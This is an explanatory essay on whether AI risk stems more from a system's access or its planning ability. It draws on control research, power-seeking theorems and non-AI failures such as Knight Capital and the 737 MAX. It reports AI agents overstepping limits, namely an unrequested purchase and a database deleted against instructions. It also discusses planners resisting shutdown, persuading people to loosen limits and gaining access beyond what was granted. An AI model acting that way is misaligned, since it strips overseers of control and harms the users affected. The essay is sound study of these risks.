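# Available Actions and Planning Ability as Sources of AI Risk

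## What separates available actions from planning ability?

An AI system can do harm because of the actions available to it or because of its planning ability. Its available actions, or action space, are everything that its tools, its permissions and the systems within its reach let it do. Its planning ability is how well it chooses and carries out sequences of steps toward an objective by modelling their consequences. The two tend to grow together, because companies have reason to give their most capable systems the most tools and access, and this makes it hard to tell which one is the main source of danger. The answer matters for policy because restricting what a system can touch is a strong safety measure if the danger comes mostly from available actions. If it comes mostly from planning ability, the restrictions may work only until a system can get around them.

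### One model in three settings

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce text in reply to text. If a company puts one behind a chat window and a user asks for a plan to travel from New York to San Francisco, the model writes an itinerary. Its only direct effect is to put words on a screen, and nothing further happens until a person acts on them.

The company then connects the same model to a computer with internet access, where it can run code. Given the same request, the model can now look up fares, fill in forms, download files and run programs it has just written. It can also delete the wrong folder. Finally, a customer attaches a payment account, and the model can buy the ticket, but it can also buy the wrong ticket or too many tickets.

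The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same in the chat window as when it has access to the payment account, and so is whatever skill it has at breaking a goal into steps. Live fares may improve the itinerary, but only by giving the model better information. With this added access, a good or bad output can have a wider range of consequences.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that a model can present different risks when it answers individual prompts than when it runs inside a continuing process of planning, action and feedback. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign, already allows for this. It treats versions with different tools as versions of one model, and assessing a model's risk under the code generally means assessing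 all the versions that together create the risk. A developer that assessed only the chat version of the travel model would miss nearly everything the other two versions could do.

### What a system can reach

An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is open to a system, such as a browser, a bank account or a robot arm. The definition goes back at least to *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. According to that paper, a system's affordances determine which of its capabilities it can currently exercise. For example, a model that can only chat may be an excellent programmer but unable to run code. Computing power is also an affordance. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which deals with AI agents that do research inside AI companies, describes the computing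 power that agents can allocate at their own discretion as especially important to measure, because it limits the number and size of the experiments they can run without a person's approval.

A permission sets how far a system may use an affordance, for instance read-only access to a folder or a spending cap on the payment account. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, illustrate the difference with a social media site. A system that can reach the site and read posts but lacks permission to publish cannot post anything, and neither can a system that has permission to publish but cannot reach the site. "Access" is shorthand for affordances and permissions together.

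Limiting a model's permissions narrows its available actions only if something enforces the limit. A model instructed to stay under $200 can still make larger purchases unless something else, such as the bank, declines them. Stix and colleagues describe a user whose only instruction to Operator, an OpenAI agent, was to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying anything.

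Security engineers follow a principle of least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its task needs, and Stix and colleagues recommend the same for AI systems. The principle governs granted access, which people give the system deliberately or carelessly. A system can also gain acquired access through its own actions, and granted access can quickly lead to it. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can then allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that developers publish for AI agents, also raises the possibility that agents will write new tools for themselves, widening their action space without human effort.

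### The software around the model

A model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to act. A tool is a function that the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that offers the model its tools, gives it memory and runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps. The model plans how to make progress on the task, the system acts on its environment with the available tools, and the model receives the outcome as new input. In the travel example, the model outputs a request to search for fares, the software runs the search, and the list of fares goes into the model's next input.

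Reid and colleagues reserve "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the added tools and modules, though many people use either word for the whole. They note that some parts of a scaffold expand what the model can do, while others, such as memory and planning modules, improve its performance. A scaffold can therefore supply some of the model's available actions and some of its planning ability.

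Tools differ a great deal in what they add. *How are AI agents used?* lists five shifts that expand the action space and amplify risk:

- from tools that only perceive to tools that act
- from constrained to unconstrained environments
- from low stakes to high stakes
- from small-scale use to use across many kinds of task and many countries
- from tools that humans wrote to tools that AI wrote

A fare search is one of the milder items on the list. A payment tool moves the system further along at least two of these dimensions, because it lets the system act and puts money at stake.

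Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. It is distinct from planning ability and from access, though easily confused with them. Suppose the travel model must show its user a confirmation button before each payment, and the user later switches the button off. The system becomes more autonomous, although the model, the account and the skill are unchanged. Reid and colleagues accordingly place the approval checkpoints that govern autonomy in the harness, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment. The European Code lists "capabilities to operate autonomously" among a model's capabilities, but it also lists the level of human oversight, with the degree of autonomy as its example, beside access to tools. Both entries are defensible, because an owner may not let a system work alone for hours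 even if it is able to.

Sources define capabilities and affordances differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) classes executing code as a capability and a system's components and design as its affordances, which is nearly the reverse of Apollo Research's usage. The Code's usage is closer to Apollo Research's. It classes long-horizon planning and skill at using tools as capabilities, and access to tools as an affordance.

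### What counts as planning

Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examines the argument that misaligned AI, meaning AI with objectives its makers did not intend, could permanently disempower humanity. The argument depends on systems that do what Carlsmith calls agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans that serve their objectives. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, choosing actions based on their expected outcomes and how well those outcomes fit what the person wants. A system counts as an agentic planner if its behaviour fits this pattern closely enough for an observer to predict it on that basis, whatever algorithm it uses and whether or not an objective is written down inside it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, meets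 this standard, while thermostats and forest fires do not.

Carlsmith then says he is not assuming "any particular set of opportunities for action in the world," so a system that can only answer questions can count as an agentic planner. By his definition, planning ability does not depend on the available actions, and the chat version of the travel model could be as much an agentic planner as the version with the payment account.

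Carlsmith adds that a system plans agentically only if it selects its outputs because they promote its objectives. Merely generating a plan is not enough. A text model prompted with the opening words of an excellent business plan may continue the document without choosing its words to bring anything about. Two chat models could print the same itinerary, one because such text tends to follow such a request and the other because of what the itinerary will lead the reader to do. Only the second would be planning agentically. Carlsmith does not assume that anyone could easily tell them apart.

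Reid and colleagues avoid the problem by using "plans" to mean only that an agent produces outputs people would associate with planning if they came from a human. This looser sense is enough for measuring how good a system's plans are, but Carlsmith needs the stricter one because he wants to know whether a system would seek power for its own ends.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, draw the lines elsewhere. They describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

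- **Affordances** delimit the scope of a system's actions and so its capacity to bring about outcomes.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A model that has only learned to predict text lacks it, they argue, but further training usually supplies it, and so can a scaffold that writes a goal into the model's input.
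- **Intelligence** covers knowledge, learning, memory and reasoning.

Planning is part of intelligence. Bengio and colleagues regard it as a special kind of reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions will be most successful. It can be explicit, as in a chess program that searches through possible lines of play, or implicit, as in a neural network that proposes a move immediately.

The goal-directedness pillar adds a source of danger beyond available actions and planning ability. A system with wide access and great skill might still aim at something harmless. The Code accounts for this with a separate list of "propensities", a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways.

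Bengio and colleagues use a person with locked-in syndrome, a paralysis of almost the entire body, as an example of lacking the first pillar, affordances. They write that such a person may be very intelligent and yet has zero affordances and cannot act causally on the world. However, many patients can still move their eyes, and some have dictated letters and even books that way. Bengio and colleagues accept a few pages later that an AI system confined to an isolated computer also has some affordances, because it interacts with its human operators.

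The two accounts therefore classify a system that only answers questions differently. For Carlsmith, it can be a full agentic planner. For Bengio and colleagues, it is less agentic than the same model with internet access, because agency itself includes the room to act. Much of the difference is over the word "agent", but it affects conclusions about risk. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the loss-of-control dangers that concern them, so removing any one would mitigate most of those dangers. Carlsmith's definition gives no similar reason to think a system is safer because it has few opportunities for action, provided that it has some.

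### Past harm, catastrophe and control

People often mix up three questions when they disagree about which factor matters more: which one explains the harms AI systems have caused so far, which would drive a catastrophe, and which is easier to limit. These questions may have different answers.

Stix and colleagues cite two cases of past harm. Operator made an unrequested purchase, and an AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. Neither looks like the result of a clever plan. A purchase takes a few clicks and deleting a database can take a single command, so the systems could cause harm because they had access to the shop or the database. Two cases are a small sample, though, and an incident in which a system had to carry out many steps to cause harm would be evidence that planning ability is a source of risk.

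Harms this small are also poor evidence about catastrophe. Stix and colleagues collected 40 scenarios of losing control of AI from the literature and found 12 concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence. All 12 were far above anything that had happened by November 2025, when they wrote. They class the purchase and the deletion as "deviation", meaning small, easily contained harm, rather than as loss of control.

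Carlsmith's reasoning about catastrophe emphasizes planning. He argues that a system that does not seek power may do a lot of harm, but its existing power limits the damage more easily, and it will not resist when people try to stop it. A system that plans, and that understands how more power would serve its objectives, has a reason to gain and keep power beyond the access it starts with. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in a May 2022 note he raised it to over 10%. He calls these rough subjective estimates.

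*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues instead that superhuman cognitive performance does not by itself establish existential danger, because the consequences depend on how a system's outputs reach the world and whether safeguards keep working. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, drawing on earlier work, describes affordances and permissions as correlating with both the likelihood and the severity of loss-of-control threats. Agents with more of them can run more and larger experiments and deploy more sub-agents without human approval. The main point of disagreement between these positions is how far a good planner can expand limited access.

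Stix and colleagues make the practical case for limiting access. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities a system would need to escape human control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. Companies also define their thresholds for automated AI research differently. Anthropic's refers to automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and Google DeepMind's to a substantial acceleration of AI progress. A spending cap or a read-only setting can be added right away, without settling these questions. Stix and colleagues call an approach based on capabilities and propensities "intuitive and ideal" but set it aside as unworkable for now, and they do not conclude that access is the deeper cause. They also expect problems with their own approach, since limits on access make a system less useful, and more advanced systems may persuade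 people to loosen the limits or find ways past them.

So a person can consistently believe that loose access explains the deleted database, that planning ability would decide whether a catastrophe happens, and that access is still the better place to start work. People make mistakes when they treat support for one of these beliefs as support for another. Payment accounts are easy to cap, but that doesn't make them the main danger, and Carlsmith's worry about strategic planners doesn't justify giving today's less capable systems write access to a database they only need to read.

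### Access to the world and access to the model

The word "access" can cause confusion because it can mean either what a model can reach in the world or who can use the model and on what terms. A chat-only product with a hundred million users gives many people access to the model but gives the model little access to the world. A research agent that twenty employees run inside a company, with code execution and the company's credentials, has a great deal of access to the world but is available to few people.

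Policy documents do not always separate a system's affordances from decisions about its deployment. The Code's list of affordances "and other systemic risk sources" includes access to tools, release and distribution strategies, and the number of business users and end-users. Apollo Research's framework treats the affordances available to the system and the decisions about who may use which functions, and when, as separate links in the causal chain.

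The two kinds of access are still connected, because people with access to a model can give it access to the world. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do this even with a system designed never to act. The user repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, has other software carry out each answer, and feeds the results back in. If the travel company sells programmers direct access to its model, any of them can attach a payment account to it, even if the company never does.

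## How do available actions and planning combine?

Giving the travel model a payment account adds to the actions it can take at each step, while better planning increases the number of steps it can usefully combine in sequence. School mathematics is enough to show how these two changes interact and where simple formulas for the interaction fail.

### Counting plans

A system that chooses among *b* actions at each of *d* steps has at most *b*ᵈ different plans, because each step multiplies the number of possible plans by up to *b*. If the travel model can do 10 things at each step (such as run a search, open a page or fill in a field) and takes 6 steps, it has at most 10⁶, or a million, plans. The true number is smaller because some actions are possible only at certain points. For example, the model can't confirm a booking before choosing a flight.

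The number of possible plans is *b*ᵈ, where *b* is the number of available actions and *d* is roughly the planning depth, or the number of steps a system can work out and carry through. Squaring the number of actions therefore has the same effect as doubling the depth. A system with 100 actions over 6 steps has 10¹² possible plans, as does one with 10 actions over 12 steps.

Doubling the number of actions increases the number of possible action sequences far less than doubling the number of steps. Going from 10 actions to 20 over 6 steps raises the count from 1 million to 64 million, while going from 6 steps to 12 with 10 actions raises it to 1 trillion. Similarly, for a system with 10 actions and 12 steps, adding an eleventh action multiplies the count by about 3, while adding a thirteenth step multiplies it by 10.

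By this count, planning depth seems to matter more than the number of actions, but a longer list of plans also takes longer to search. A computer that checks a million plans a second needs more than 11 days to try all 10¹² of them, and about 36 days with the eleventh action. So extra actions help only a system that can find the few good plans among the many useless ones.

The number of possible plans is also a poor guide to harm. If a chat model writes 500-word replies from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible replies has about 2,350 digits, and nearly all of those replies are gibberish on a screen. A model that can only choose whether to press a button that empties a bank account has just two plans, but it is far more dangerous.

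The number of possible action sequences depends on how someone describes the actions. Buying a ticket may be one action, "buy", or 40 keystrokes on a 100-key keyboard, which allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of that length. The purchase has the same result either way. Estimating harm requires knowing which outcomes the system can bring about, how bad they are, and how likely it is to choose a plan that leads to them.

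### A tool as a stored plan

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh found a way to treat a long course of action as a single action in reinforcement learning (training systems through reward). In *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999), they call such a course an option and define it by the situations in which the system can start it, a rule for choosing each action while it runs, and a condition for stopping. One of their examples is travelling to a distant city.

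A fare-search tool fits this definition well. The model can call it once it has a route and a date. The code then opens the airline sites, fills in the forms and reads the prices, and it stops when it has a list or an error message. The programmer did the planning in advance, so the model only has to decide to call the tool. If the search would otherwise take 12 steps with 10 possible actions at each, the model now chooses once among 11 actions, the original 10 and the tool, instead of choosing among 10¹² sequences.

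The gain in reliability can be just as large. Suppose the model gets each of the 12 steps right 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and any single error ruins the task. It then succeeds 0.9¹², or about 28%, of the time. Replacing the 12 steps with one tool call that works 90% of the time raises the success rate to 90%. Improving the model instead, until it gets each step right 99% of the time, raises the success rate to 0.99¹², or about 89%. Someone who saw only the success rates could hardly tell whether the developer had added a tool or trained a better model.

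A developer can reach the same 89% without doing either. If the software checks each step and lets the model retry once after an error, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. This works only if the check catches every error, the second attempt does not repeat the first mistake, and the model can safely redo the step. Repeating a search does no harm, but repeating a payment may mean paying twice. How much real scaffolds add has to be measured, but the arithmetic shows how software around a weak planner can substitute for a stronger planner.

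Stored plans also become less useful as models improve. A model that is 99% reliable per step gains about one percentage point from the 90% tool. At 99.9% reliability, the model completes the 12 steps about 99% of the time on its own and does better without the tool.

Some tools give a model new access, while others only store plans. An option, as Sutton, Precup and Singh define it, consists of actions that the system could already take. It makes some outcomes easier to reach, but a perfect planner could have reached them without it. A payment account gives new access, because no sequence of searches and page views will buy a ticket until someone connects one. Many tools do both. For example, a payment tool that also fills in the checkout form stores a plan as well as granting access. The two effects can be separated by asking what a perfect planner would gain from the tool. That gain comes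 from access, and any further benefit to a weaker planner comes from the stored plan.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings, whatever its goals. They treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives it by sensing what happens afterwards. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the largest amount of information the agent could send through its actions to its own later senses. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the formula for a single step, which in simplified notation is:

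E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here *s* is the current state of the world, A is the agent's action, S′ is what the agent senses next, and p(A) gives the probability that it picks each action. I(A; S′ | s) is the mutual information between action and result, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what the agent senses next. Taking the maximum means choosing the p(A) that makes this number largest.

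The formula is much simpler in a deterministic world, where each action always has the same result. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the idea, that empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. A system with eight buttons that open eight different screens has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If four of the buttons open the same error page, the system can reach only five different screens and has about 2.3 bits. If every button opens a screen at random, the system has 0 bits, however many buttons there are.

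In a deterministic world where every plan has a different result, empowerment over *d* steps with *b* actions available at each is the logarithm of the number of plans, log₂(*b*ᵈ) = *d* × log₂ *b*. This is about 40 bits for 10 actions over 12 steps and for 100 actions over 6. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give this value as the general upper limit. They use a generous version of empowerment, in which each action can depend on what has happened so far and the whole path counts. Klyubin and colleagues' original version fixes the sequence of actions in advance and considers only where it ends. In both versions, actions that make no perceptible difference add nothing, so empowerment avoids one of the flaws in counting plans.

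Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Their first example is a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They say empowerment can also cover money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees, and the sugar around a bacterium.

The formula for empowerment has no term for the agent's skill, so two travel models with the same access have the same empowerment even if one plans far better than the other. Actual empowerment is therefore close to a pure measure of available actions. Salge and colleagues distinguish it from the agent's own estimate of its empowerment, which depends on how well the agent understands the world.

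Empowerment has two weaknesses as a measure of risk. First, it counts only effects that the agent can perceive. A system that emails thousands of strangers and never learns what happened gets no empowerment from its effect on them, though it may harm them. Second, it treats all distinguishable outcomes alike, so choosing among 1,024 screen colours counts as 10 bits, while choosing whether to empty a bank account counts as 1 bit.

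Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study AI assistants meant to preserve their human users' power, and prove that the second weakness can be severe. In some environments, an assistant that maximises its user's empowerment will choose an interface with broad control over things that don't matter to any of the user's possible goals, even when another interface would let the user achieve every one of them. In simulations of random environments that excluded such extreme cases, the measures they compared, including empowerment and goal attainment, were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

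### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals into the measure. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they write their version in capitals, as POWER. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which a system moves between states by taking actions. A reward function gives every state a number, and each reward function stands for one possible goal. In simplified notation, the POWER of a state *s* is:

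POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

V(s, R) is the total reward a perfect planner would collect from *s* if its goal were R. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the system has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. They then average over the goals the system might have.

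Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanently shut-down system stays in one state, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random number. If a system can move to any of *n* states in one step and stay there, a perfect planner picks the best one, and POWER is the average of the largest of *n* random numbers, which is *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 2/3 for two states, 3/4 for three and 9/10 for nine. The second option adds about 0.17 and the tenth adds less than 0.01, so even a perfect planner gains less from each new option when its goals are random in this way.

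Turner and colleagues argue that POWER handles some cases better than empowerment does. Calculating empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to look, and in one of their examples the answer depends on whether that number is odd or even. In another, two states have equal empowerment although one gives the agent more control over the path it takes. They accept that measuring control over whole paths might fix this, and the version Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use measures whole paths.

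The perfect planner is a strong assumption. Turner and colleagues point out that some course of action would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the plans a particular system would come up with. They illustrate it with an environment that has five end states and 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. From the start, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to the fifth.

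An agent exploring at random will soon find three of the end states but is very unlikely to find the two that each depend on a single action. The environment stays the same throughout, and the agent's power grows only because it learns and plans better. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its average results are:

| What the agent can do | End states it can choose among | Average result |
|---|---|---|
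| Act at random | None | 1/2 |
| Reach the three easy end states | 3 | 3/4 |
| Reach every end state | 5 | 5/6 |

The best direction also depends on how well the agent plans. The agent that knows three end states does better going left, which keeps two known options open, than going right, which leaves only one. A perfect planner does better going right, where it has three options. The same access can therefore be worth a lot to one planner and almost nothing to another.

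Empowerment does not account for planning skill, and POWER assumes perfect planning. Turner and colleagues' second version of POWER accounts for how well a particular system plans, so comparing their two versions separates access from planning. In the example, the most any agent could get from the environment is 5/6, and the middling agent gets 3/4. The difference of 1/12 is access the agent already has but could use only with better planning, without anyone granting a new permission.

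POWER is therefore useful for thinking about limits on AI systems. If a company restricts a system so tightly that even a perfect planner could do little, the company doesn't need to know how well the model plans. But the calculation covers only the states and actions that someone has included in it. If the company forgets that the system can persuade an employee, the calculated POWER will be too low.

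### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues also use POWER to study whether good planners will try to widen their own options. They prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal in many environments. Specifically, if an environment has the right symmetry, then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. A perfect planner would avoid shutdown for most goals, because shutdown leaves a system with one state forever.

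If real systems behaved this way, better planners would seek more access, so planning and access would not be independent. Turner and colleagues limit their result to perfect planners in finite environments that they can fully observe, whereas real tasks are partly hidden and trained systems are rarely perfect. They also show that seeking POWER is not always the best choice. In one small example with two moves, the move that leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is best for only a third of random goals.

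In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that arguments about catastrophe depend on AI systems pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and that showing power to be useful is far from enough to establish this. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He also objects that the theorems treat designers as having no say over a system's goals, although designers choose rewards with some care.

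His best argument is against relying on counting states. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that a system can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Defenders of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated system would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same, but then they can't rely on counting states to conclude that systems will avoid shutdown. If they instead accept that systems would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless.

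This is in effect the same problem as with counting keystrokes, because the total depends on how finely someone divides up the world. Thorstad's objections weaken the theorems as evidence about what AI systems will want, but they do much less to weaken POWER as a measure of what a system could do with its access if it wanted something harmful.

### Risk as access times planning

In Turner and colleagues' example, a random agent gets 1/2 however many options it has. A perfect planner with only one option also gets 1/2. Neither access nor planning adds anything without the other, which suggests multiplying them. Bengio and colleagues point the same way with their claim that loss of control requires affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness together. Leaving goals aside by assuming that the system has harmful ones, score access and planning from 0 to 1 and let:

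risk = access × planning

The following two systems have the same risk, but for opposite reasons. The scores are invented.

| System | Access | Planning | Risk | Risk if access rises by 0.1 | Risk if planning rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled planner in a chat window | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Clumsy agent with wide permissions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

For the skilled planner, extra access adds four times as much risk as the same amount of extra planning, and for the clumsy agent the reverse is true. A small increase in one factor adds risk in proportion to the size of the other, so the scarcer factor always has the larger marginal effect. The same is true of reductions. Taking 0.1 of access away from the skilled planner halves its risk to 0.08, while taking away 0.1 of planning cuts it only to 0.14. In this model, which factor matters more depends on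 how much of each a system already has.

The result depends on comparing equal steps in access and planning, and nobody has a scale on which a tenth of one equals a tenth of the other. If both factors change by the same percentage, they matter equally, because a 10% rise in either one raises the risk by 10%, whatever the starting point. The scarcer factor still deserves attention because it often has the most room to grow. A company can greatly expand a chat model's access in an afternoon by connecting it to a browser and the company's files, but greatly improving its planning ability usually means training a better model.

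Multiplication also makes it hard to tell how much each factor contributed to an increase in risk. Suppose a company doubles a system's access from 0.2 to 0.4 and its planning from 0.4 to 0.8. Risk rises from 0.08 to 0.32. Either change alone would have added 0.08, but together they add 0.24, and the remaining 0.08 can't be attributed to either change alone. For the same reason, if researchers give a weak model more tools and find little extra danger, they have learned little about what a strong model would do with the same tools.

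The model fits harms that take a deliberate series of steps, but not accidents. It assigns zero risk to a system with no planning ability, yet such a system can still delete files if it has permission to. Better planning may make accidents rarer. In the 12-step task, a system that is 90% reliable per step makes at least one mistake 72% of the time, compared with 11% for a system that is 99% reliable. If each mistake could destroy something, the better planner would be safer with the same tools, as long as its goals were harmless.

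### When a planner can obtain access

The product also assumes that people set the level of access and that planning doesn't change it, but a good enough planner could change it. Bengio and colleagues note that abilities such as persuasion and hacking let a system do more, through people and through infrastructure that computers control. A system that still needed human labour might pay people to do tasks for it. Bengio and colleagues also warn against thinking of internet access as narrow, since the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. In the product model, persuasion and hacking skills would count as part of planning, yet using them increases access.

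A toy calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose that in each round a system adds to its access in proportion to its planning ability, while the people defending against it take back half of what it had, by revoking passwords and closing accounts:

next access = access × (1 + planning − 0.5)

With planning at 0.3, access shrinks by a fifth every round, and the defenders win. With planning at 0.8, it grows by 30% every round, and a system that starts at 0.1 reaches full access (a score of 1) in nine rounds. The tipping point is 0.5. Below it, limits on access hold, and the product remains a reasonable guide. Above it, the access that people grant affects only how soon the system reaches full access. With planning at 0.8, halving the starting access to 0.05 delays full access until the twelfth round.

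The numbers are made up, and it would take evidence from real systems to know whether they can gain access faster than people take it away. But in the calculation, defenders can stop the growth in two ways without making the system a worse planner. They can give it no access to start with, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. This is hard with a useful system, because even one that only answers questions can influence the people who read its answers. Defenders can also take access back faster. If they removed 90% of it each round instead of half, the access of the system with planning at 0.8 would shrink by 10% a round.

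## How much harm can broad access do without much planning?

Systems that can't plan can still cause very large accidents. In 2012, trading software ran out of control for about 45 minutes and lost its owner more than $460 million. In 2018 and 2019, a flight-control program contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Both programs followed fixed rules and did no planning.

### Knight Capital's order router

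Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used an automated router called SMARS to take customers' orders from the rest of its trading system and send them to exchanges, splitting large orders into smaller ones where necessary. SMARS handled roughly 1% of all trading in shares listed in the United States. The main account of the router's failure is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

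SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending orders once a customer had all the shares they wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, reusing the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

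On August 1 the eighth server received orders with the flag set to "yes" and started Power Peg. With no working counter, it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

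The server did no planning and only repeated one step. A slightly better ability to check results would have prevented the loss. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

SMARS had authority to trade on the exchanges in Knight's name and with Knight's money. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but no software blocked orders that would take the account over it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool that gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and was delayed when trading was heavy.

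Knight's staff took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

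According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. It began with an ordinary clerical mistake, which the router's access turned into a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s, and these changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft feel like the older models, so that pilots would not need simulator training. When a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

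Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the first crash. According to its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, in high-speed flight. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far.

The difference matters because pilots need time to react. At its normal rate of 0.81 degrees in three seconds, MCAS would take about two seconds to move the stabilizer 0.6 degrees, the original limit, and about nine seconds to move it 2.5 degrees, the new limit. Boeing followed official guidance and assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within three seconds. MCAS would already have stopped by then under the original limit, but under the new one it could keep pushing the nose down for another six seconds.

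The limit also applied only to each activation. If a pilot used the electric trim switches to move the stabilizer back, MCAS reset and could activate again five seconds later, so there was no fixed limit on the total movement. Boeing considered repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one, because it assumed pilots would fully correct each movement. It tested a false activation in the simulator only up to 0.6 degrees.

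On October 29, 2018, readings from two sensors on opposite sides of Lion Air flight 610 differed by about 21 degrees because one sensor was faulty. MCAS, which relied on the faulty sensor, activated more than 20 times, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

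MCAS pushed the nose down again each time the crew raised it because it gave the same response to the same false reading. It had no objective and did not adapt to anything the crew did, though it must have seemed like an opponent to them.

The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize the problem, used two cutout switches to disable the automatic movement, and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 had the same switches but did not use them. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and the training, so the crew did not know what was causing the problem. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board, and within days aviation authorities had grounded the model worldwide.

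Boeing said its revised MCAS software would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabilizer further than pilots could counter with the control column. These changes limit when MCAS can act and what it can do, without improving its planning.

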